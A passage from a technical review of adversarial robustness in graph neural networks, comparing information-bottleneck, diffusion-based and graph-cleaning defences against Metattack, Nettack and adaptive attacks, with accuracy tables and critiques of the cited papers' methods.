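Zügner and Günnemann's test of clean weights on an attacked graph supports the view that weights matter more than pairing. The GCN lost almost no accuracy, even though it received the attacked structure together with the attributes that structure was built for. The damage came from training on the attacked structure, and structural fine-tuning involves very little such training. Li and colleagues' finding that Metattack concentrates its changes around training nodes also supports this view.

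There is also direct evidence that the length of training matters. In *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025) measured a GCN's accuracy after every epoch on Cora and Citeseer. Accuracy on the clean graph rose and then levelled off, while accuracy under attack peaked and then fell. They recommend stopping training at that peak. Ai and colleagues' plots show a similar decline for an ordinary GCN trained on graphs altered by Metattack.

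The theory that Ennadir and colleagues offer for this is much weaker than the experiment. They derive an upper limit on how much an attack can change a GCN's output, and each layer contributes the factor

$$2^t\,\|W_0\| + 2^{t+1}\,\|W_*\|,$$

where $t$ is the number of epochs, $W_0$ the initial weights and $W_*$ the weights towards which training converges. The limit rises with $t$, but a higher upper limit doesn't mean that the actual harm increases. After 200 epochs, $2^t$ exceeds $10^{60}$, so the limit rules out nothing. They give a tighter version that grows more slowly when the learning rate is small. Both versions compare the outputs of one trained model on two graphs, which describes evasion, whereas Ai and colleagues study poisoning.

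Early stopping explains the results of progressive training less well. The last stage of progressive training uses the whole attacked graph and continues until the loss stops falling, yet the GCN reached 81.1% accuracy on Cora. Ai and colleagues' plots show the GCN's accuracy levelling off after about 100 epochs instead of collapsing. The last stage might be short, because weights that already fit the training nodes leave little loss to reduce. Randomly sampling edges in the early stages may also act as regularisation, since the model cannot rely on any particular false edge. Neither explanation requires the embeddings to replace the attributes.

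A few experiments could distinguish between these explanations. The most important control is an ordinary GCN that starts from random weights, trains on the attacked graph and stops at the epoch with the best validation accuracy. If it came close to 79% on Cora under a 20% Metattack, early stopping alone would account for most of the benefit of fine-tuning. If it fell far short, the pre-trained weights would matter too.

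To test whether the protection comes from breaking the pairing, researchers could apply both training methods to graphs altered by DICE or Structack, which don't deliberately create one. If the methods protect the classifier similarly well against these attacks, after allowing for how much damage each attack does, that would mean they work for some other reason.

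## Do defences that limit or filter information hold up?

A defender can limit how much information a GNN takes from the graph, or try to remove the false edges before the GNN uses them. Several methods of both kinds use information theory to decide what to keep.

### The graph information bottleneck

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Information Bottleneck*, train a GNN to compute node vectors $Z$ that keep what predicts the labels and little else. With $G = (X,A)$, they minimise

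$$-I(Y;Z) + \beta\, I(G;Z).$$

The first term rewards information about the labels. The second penalises all the information $Z$ retains from the graph, with strength $\beta$. Compressing $Z$ in this way is meant to leave out the attacker's changes. By the data processing inequality, compression cannot restore information that an attack has removed, so any benefit must come from better use of what remains.

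Neither term can be calculated directly, partly because there is only one graph to learn from. Wu and colleagues assume that a node depends only on nodes a few steps away, and replace both terms with bounds. The first becomes the usual cross-entropy, and the second splits into a structure penalty and an attribute penalty.

For the structure penalty, "Graph Information Bottleneck" modifies a graph attention network (GAT) to sample neighbours at random, using its attention weights as the probabilities. GIB-Cat draws two or three neighbours with replacement, while GIB-Bern decides separately whether to include each neighbour. The penalty is the KL divergence between these probabilities and a reference, which gives all neighbours equal probability in GIB-Cat and is a constant inclusion probability in GIB-Bern. For the attribute penalty, the model draws each node's vector from a normal distribution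 and compares that distribution with a mixture of normal distributions shared by all nodes.

The structure penalty doesn't favour real edges over false ones. If a node has four neighbours, the penalty is 2 bits when the model always samples the same one and zero when it samples all four with equal probability. If one of the four is false, equal sampling still selects it in a quarter of the draws, and only the classification loss discourages this. The bound also requires a reference distribution that doesn't depend on the graph, but a uniform distribution over a node's actual neighbours depends on its edges. The penalty can therefore be zero even though the sample reveals some of the structure.

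Wu and colleagues tested the method with Nettack on 40 nodes per graph. Each change could flip an edge or a single attribute, so these weren't purely structural attacks. The table gives accuracy on the targets, in per cent, after one and four changes:

| Graph and model | Clean | Evasion, 1 | Evasion, 4 | Poisoning, 1 | Poisoning, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GAT | 77.8 | 48.0 | 32.5 | 50.5 | 26.0 |
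| Cora, GIB-Cat | 77.6 | 63.0 | 36.5 | 60.0 | 30.0 |
| Pubmed, GAT | 78.6 | 41.0 | 31.0 | 39.5 | 25.5 |
| Pubmed, GIB-Cat | 85.1 | 72.0 | 31.5 | 71.0 | 28.5 |
| Citeseer, GAT | 72.3 | 49.0 | 18.0 | 38.0 | 12.0 |
| Citeseer, GIB-Cat | 68.6 | 51.0 | 26.5 | 30.0 | 6.5 |

The gain on Pubmed is very large after one change but almost gone after four. On Citeseer, the bottleneck beat an ordinary GAT under evasion but fell below it under poisoning. Wu and colleagues point out that many Citeseer nodes have very few edges, which favours a filter that deletes links between dissimilar nodes. That may explain why such a filter did better under poisoning, but not why the bottleneck helped under evasion and hurt under poisoning.

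In an ablation on Cora, the structure penalty alone scored less than a point below both penalties together, on average. The attribute penalty alone helped less. But the structure-only version also samples neighbours at random, which may act as regularisation, so the ablation doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the sampling.

### Why a plain bottleneck leaves much of the damage

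Dai, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Framework of Graph Information Bottleneck for Robustness and Membership Privacy*, added a standard bottleneck term to a GCN without changing how it combines neighbours. They also tested Wu and colleagues' model (GIB), the Jaccard filter and their own method, RM-GIB. They used few labels, 2% of the nodes on Cora and Citeseer and 0.5% on Pubmed. The Metattack budget was 20%, and Nettack targeted 15% of the nodes. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

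| Graph and attack | GCN | GCN with bottleneck | GIB | Jaccard filter | RM-GIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, clean | 73.2 | 73.1 | 72.5 | 68.9 | 78.5 |
| Cora, Metattack | 61.9 | 66.3 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 71.1 |
| Cora, Nettack | 54.6 | 58.0 | 60.1 | 58.6 | 65.6 |
| Citeseer, clean | 72.1 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 73.9 |
| Citeseer, Metattack | 64.1 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 70.5 | 72.1 |
| Citeseer, Nettack | 62.3 | 63.1 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 69.9 |
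| Pubmed, clean | 79.8 | – | 78.1 | 79.5 | 81.4 |
| Pubmed, Metattack | 67.5 | – | 61.5 | 74.1 | 77.3 |
| Pubmed, Nettack | 68.2 | – | 67.5 | 74.0 | 75.0 |

The plain bottleneck recovered 4.4 of the 11.3 points that Metattack removed on Cora, and 2.7 of the 8.0 on Citeseer. Against Nettack, it recovered less than a fifth of the loss on either graph.

Dai and colleagues blame the order of operations, because a GCN mixes each node's vector with those of its neighbours before the bottleneck compresses the result. If a node with the value +1 has a false neighbour with the value −1, their average is 0, and compressing that 0 cannot reveal which value was false, so a defence has to reject the false neighbour before averaging.

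GIB selects neighbours first, but under Metattack it was no better than the plain bottleneck on Cora or Citeseer, and on Pubmed it was six points worse than an undefended GCN. Selecting neighbours evidently doesn't help much unless the model learns to select the right ones, and a few labels may not be enough to learn that from.

RM-GIB adds guidance on which edges to keep. It compresses each node's attributes separately, then uses the attributes at both ends of an edge to decide whether to keep it. The guidance comes from a second network, which learns to distinguish linked pairs of nodes from random pairs by their attributes. RM-GIB treats linked pairs with low scores as probable false edges. It also trains on its own predicted labels for the unlabelled nodes. Removing either the second network's guidance or the predicted labels lowered accuracy on the attacked Cora graph.

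RM-GIB beat the GCN by 9.2 points on Cora under Metattack, but it was already 5.3 points ahead on the clean graph, so part of its lead has nothing to do with the attack. A bottleneck isn't essential for such results. Elastic, a GNN that smooths vectors over the graph while tolerating some abrupt differences, reached 70.2% on Cora under the same Metattack.

RGIB, the unsupervised bottleneck from *Toward Enhanced Robustness in Unsupervised Graph Representation Learning*, trains against simulated attacks on its own objective. These attacks change only attributes, because searching over edges during training would take too much computation. A proof for a linear GCN supports treating attribute and edge changes as similar, but an attacker who picks specific edges may still find changes that training did not simulate.

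### Cleaning the graph by diffusion

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification*, try to remove the false edges. Their method, DiffSP, uses a diffusion model, which learns to rebuild data after random noise has corrupted them. It addresses evasion only, so it can learn from clean data:

1. Train a classifier and a diffusion model on clean graphs.
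2. When an attacked graph arrives, estimate the local intrinsic dimensionality of each node, which is roughly the number of dimensions that the data around it fill. The estimate uses distances in the classifier's last hidden layer, and a high value suggests an attack.
3. Multiply the values at the two ends of each edge, and add more noise to edges with high products.
4. Rebuild the edges step by step with the diffusion model, then classify.

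Random rebuilding could produce a plausible graph that differs from the original. To prevent this, DiffSP guides each step with transfer entropy. If $\hat G_t$ is the graph at step $t$ (the steps count down) and $G'$ is the attacked graph, this is the conditional mutual information

$$I(\hat G_{t-1};G'|\hat G_t).$$

The guidance term measures how much information the attacked graph provides about the next graph beyond what the current graph provides. Luo and colleagues want it to be high because most edges in the attacked graph are genuine. However, it uses no labels and counts false edges the same way as real ones. Accuracy fell when they made the guidance too strong, which they attribute to the attacker's changes returning.

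To estimate entropy, they build a matrix of similarities between all pairs of node vectors and scale it so that its diagonal sums to 1. The entropy is $-\log\sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ are the matrix's eigenvalues. It is zero if all nodes have the same vector and $\log n$ (11.4 bits for Cora) if all $n$ nodes are completely dissimilar. To estimate the joint entropy of several graphs, they multiply the matrices entry by entry.

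Transfer entropy is the difference between two conditional entropies, and their derivation calculates these incorrectly. A conditional entropy $H(U|V)$ equals $H(U,V) - H(V)$, but they divide the two terms instead of subtracting. If $H(U,V)$ is 3 bits and $H(V)$ is 2 bits, the correct answer is 1 bit, but division gives 1.5. The final update rule, as printed, also has a minus sign that would lower the quantity it should raise. Removing the guidance reduced accuracy, so the guidance seems useful, but the result doesn't show that transfer entropy is the reason.

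Luo and colleagues list nine attacks, three on graph classification and six on node classification, with PRBCD in both groups. The table gives node classification accuracy in per cent. GR-BCD is a greedy version of PRBCD, and the Nettack figures cover only the 40 nodes it targets.

| Attack and budget | Cora, GCN | Cora, DiffSP | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, DiffSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBCD, 10% | 55.6 | 75.1 | 45.1 | 64.4 |
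| GR-BCD, 10% | 66.3 | 76.8 | 50.6 | 65.6 |
| Nettack, 5 edges | 49.3 | 77.8 | 60.8 | 78.8 |
| Min-max, 10% | 59.9 | 75.0 | 52.1 | 61.6 |
| DICE, 20% | 69.6 | 76.0 | 57.5 | 65.4 |
| Random additions, 30% | 70.4 | 77.6 | 56.2 | 66.8 |

These gains are large, but the test setting favours the defence. The diffusion model apparently learns from the clean version of the same graph that it later has to clean. A defender who has that version could compare it with the attacked graph and delete every new edge. On Photo, a network of products, DiffSP was also about a point less accurate than an ordinary GCN under DICE and random additions.

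The tests on whole graphs are more convincing because the attacked graphs are new to the model. IMDB-BINARY is a collection of graphs of people linked through films, and the task is to classify each graph as action or romance. Under a 20% PRBCD attack, a GCN was 50.9% accurate and DiffSP was 74.1% accurate. A diffusion model trained on a related collection of film graphs reached 73.9%, so it must have learned something general about such graphs.

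### Scoring a graph's pollution

A defender facing poisoning has no clean graph to learn from. Feng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Self-Refining Normal Graph Structures for Robust Defense against Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks*, therefore start with the attacked graph and build a more trustworthy one:

1. Score how poorly each node matches the nodes around it, using an anomaly detector called CoLA. Remove the edges whose two ends have the highest combined scores.
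2. Train an encoder $f$, without labels, on the rough graph $G$ that remains.
3. Put back some of the removed edges at random to form a candidate graph $G'$.
4. Accept $G'$ if its pollution score is below a threshold, fine-tune the encoder on the accepted graph, and repeat.

The score, called graph pollution degree, is the mutual information between the rough graph and its embeddings, minus the same quantity for the candidate. Graph representation vulnerability has the same formula, but compares the clean graph with the attacked one. If false edges return, the encoder should represent the candidate less well, so the score rises. Feng and colleagues correctly treat a high score as a warning in their decision rule, although they state at one point that a lower score means more pollution.

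Deep Graph Infomax (DGI) estimates the mutual information for each graph by training a discriminator to tell whether a node's embedding belongs with a summary of the whole graph or comes from a corrupted copy. The better the discriminator performs, the higher the estimated mutual information. The threshold of 0.0005 is on the scale of this training objective, not in bits.

They tested the method against projected gradient descent, Metattack and random changes, at rates of 5% to 40%. The table shows percentage accuracy under projected gradient descent at the 20% rate. STRG, a defence by Li and colleagues, is meant to reduce the shift between training and test nodes.

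| Graph | DGI, undefended | Removal with CoLA only | STRG | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 60.3 | 62.5 | 63.5 | 67.0 |
| Citeseer | 54.2 | 58.8 | 58.0 | 62.3 |
| Pubmed | 42.8 | 43.3 | 50.1 | 54.7 |
| Polblogs | 80.3 | 81.6 | 83.4 | 84.1 |

The full method beat removal alone on every graph, so restoring edges and fine-tuning seem to help. The pollution score's contribution is less clear, because the ablation only replaces the method that produces the rough graph. At a 40% rate on Cora, accuracy was 59.2%, about the same as Lei and colleagues' features-only classifier. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that the method relies on homophily.

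### Attacks designed for the defence

A defence can look strong only because the attacker designed the attack for a different model. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues tested seven defences with adaptive attacks. They sorted 49 published defences by how they work and mostly chose the most cited example of each type. They did this before running any experiments, so the seven weren't picked for being weak.

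Their attacks use gradients computed through the whole defence, including its training when the attack is poisoning. If a component blocks or distorts the gradient, they replace it with a smoother substitute while searching for edges to change, then test the chosen edges on the original defence. They also combine projected gradient descent with Metattack's meta-gradient, and this combination often does more harm than Metattack itself.

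SVD-GCN, for example, keeps only the main patterns in the adjacency matrix, which filters out many of Nettack's edges. Gradients through this filter are unstable, so Mujkanovic and colleagues weighted each possible edge by how well it fits the patterns that the filter keeps. This let the attack choose edges that the filter would not remove. In two of their four settings on Cora-ML, accuracy fell to 24% and 9%.

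All seven defences lost a large part of their reported advantage. Most did no better, or only slightly better, than an undefended GCN, and some did worse. The attack budgets were modest, at 5% of the edges for global evasion and 2.5% for global poisoning.

One of the seven, RGCN, is closely related to the information bottleneck. It represents nodes as normal distributions, and Wu and colleagues consider it to include essentially their attribute penalty but not their structure penalty. Its failure suggests that limiting attribute information alone offers little protection, but doesn't show how the structure penalty would perform under the same kind of attack.

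### Tests since 2025

GNNGuard was also among the seven, yet it looks very robust in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. With one changed edge on Cora, evasion attacks fooled it on 6% to 8% of the targets, compared with 13% to 32% for a GCN. The benchmark also ran PRBCD against the defended models themselves, and the results differed only marginally from those with a fixed surrogate. But it deliberately leaves out attacks designed to get around a defence's central mechanism, like the one used on SVD-GCN. Running a standard attack on a defended model may not be an adequate test if the model's filter hides the useful gradients.

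*RGDM* (2026) reports a more demanding test of another diffusion-based defence, which generates additional graph structure for training. In one version, the attacker ran Metattack with a 25% budget on the graph after the defence had processed it. This bypasses the diffusion model but doesn't search for input edges that would pass through it. A second version, which followed gradients through the selection of edges, comes closer to such a search. The defence kept an advantage in both, though the paper cautions that this doesn't guarantee protection against other attacks with full knowledge.

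An attacker who knows about the Jaccard filter can choose edges that pass it. *GPromptShield* (2026) makes the same argument about most defences, because they use a chosen property to separate false edges from real ones. *Adaptive Multi-Space Defense Framework Against Adversarial Attacks* makes it about methods that clean the graph. RM-GIB and the pollution method probably share this weakness, because RM-GIB's filter relies on attributes and the pollution method relies on a node resembling its surroundings.

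None of the main defences in this section, nor the two training methods based on the pairwise effect, has an adaptive structural attack among its main published tests:

| Defence | Attacks in the original tests | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Graph information bottleneck | Nettack | None; the related RGCN did poorly |
| GCN with a plain bottleneck | Metattack, Nettack | None |
| RM-GIB | Metattack, Nettack | None |
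| DiffSP | Eight different evasion attacks | None through the diffusion model |
| Graph pollution degree | Projected gradient descent, Metattack, random changes | None |
| Structural fine-tuning | Metattack, GraD, PRBCD | None described |
| Progressive structural training | Metattack, GraD, PRBCD | None described |

Structural fine-tuning should be one of the easier defences to attack in this way. Its pre-training ignores the edges, so the attacker can treat the resulting weights as constants and trace gradients through only the three to five epochs that use the altered graph, compared with the 100 training steps Metattack normally traces. Progressive training is harder to attack because it samples edges at random, but an attacker could average the gradient over several samples. Mujkanovic and colleagues handled similar randomness in ProGNN, a defence that learns a cleaner graph while it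 trains, by using several models with different random seeds.
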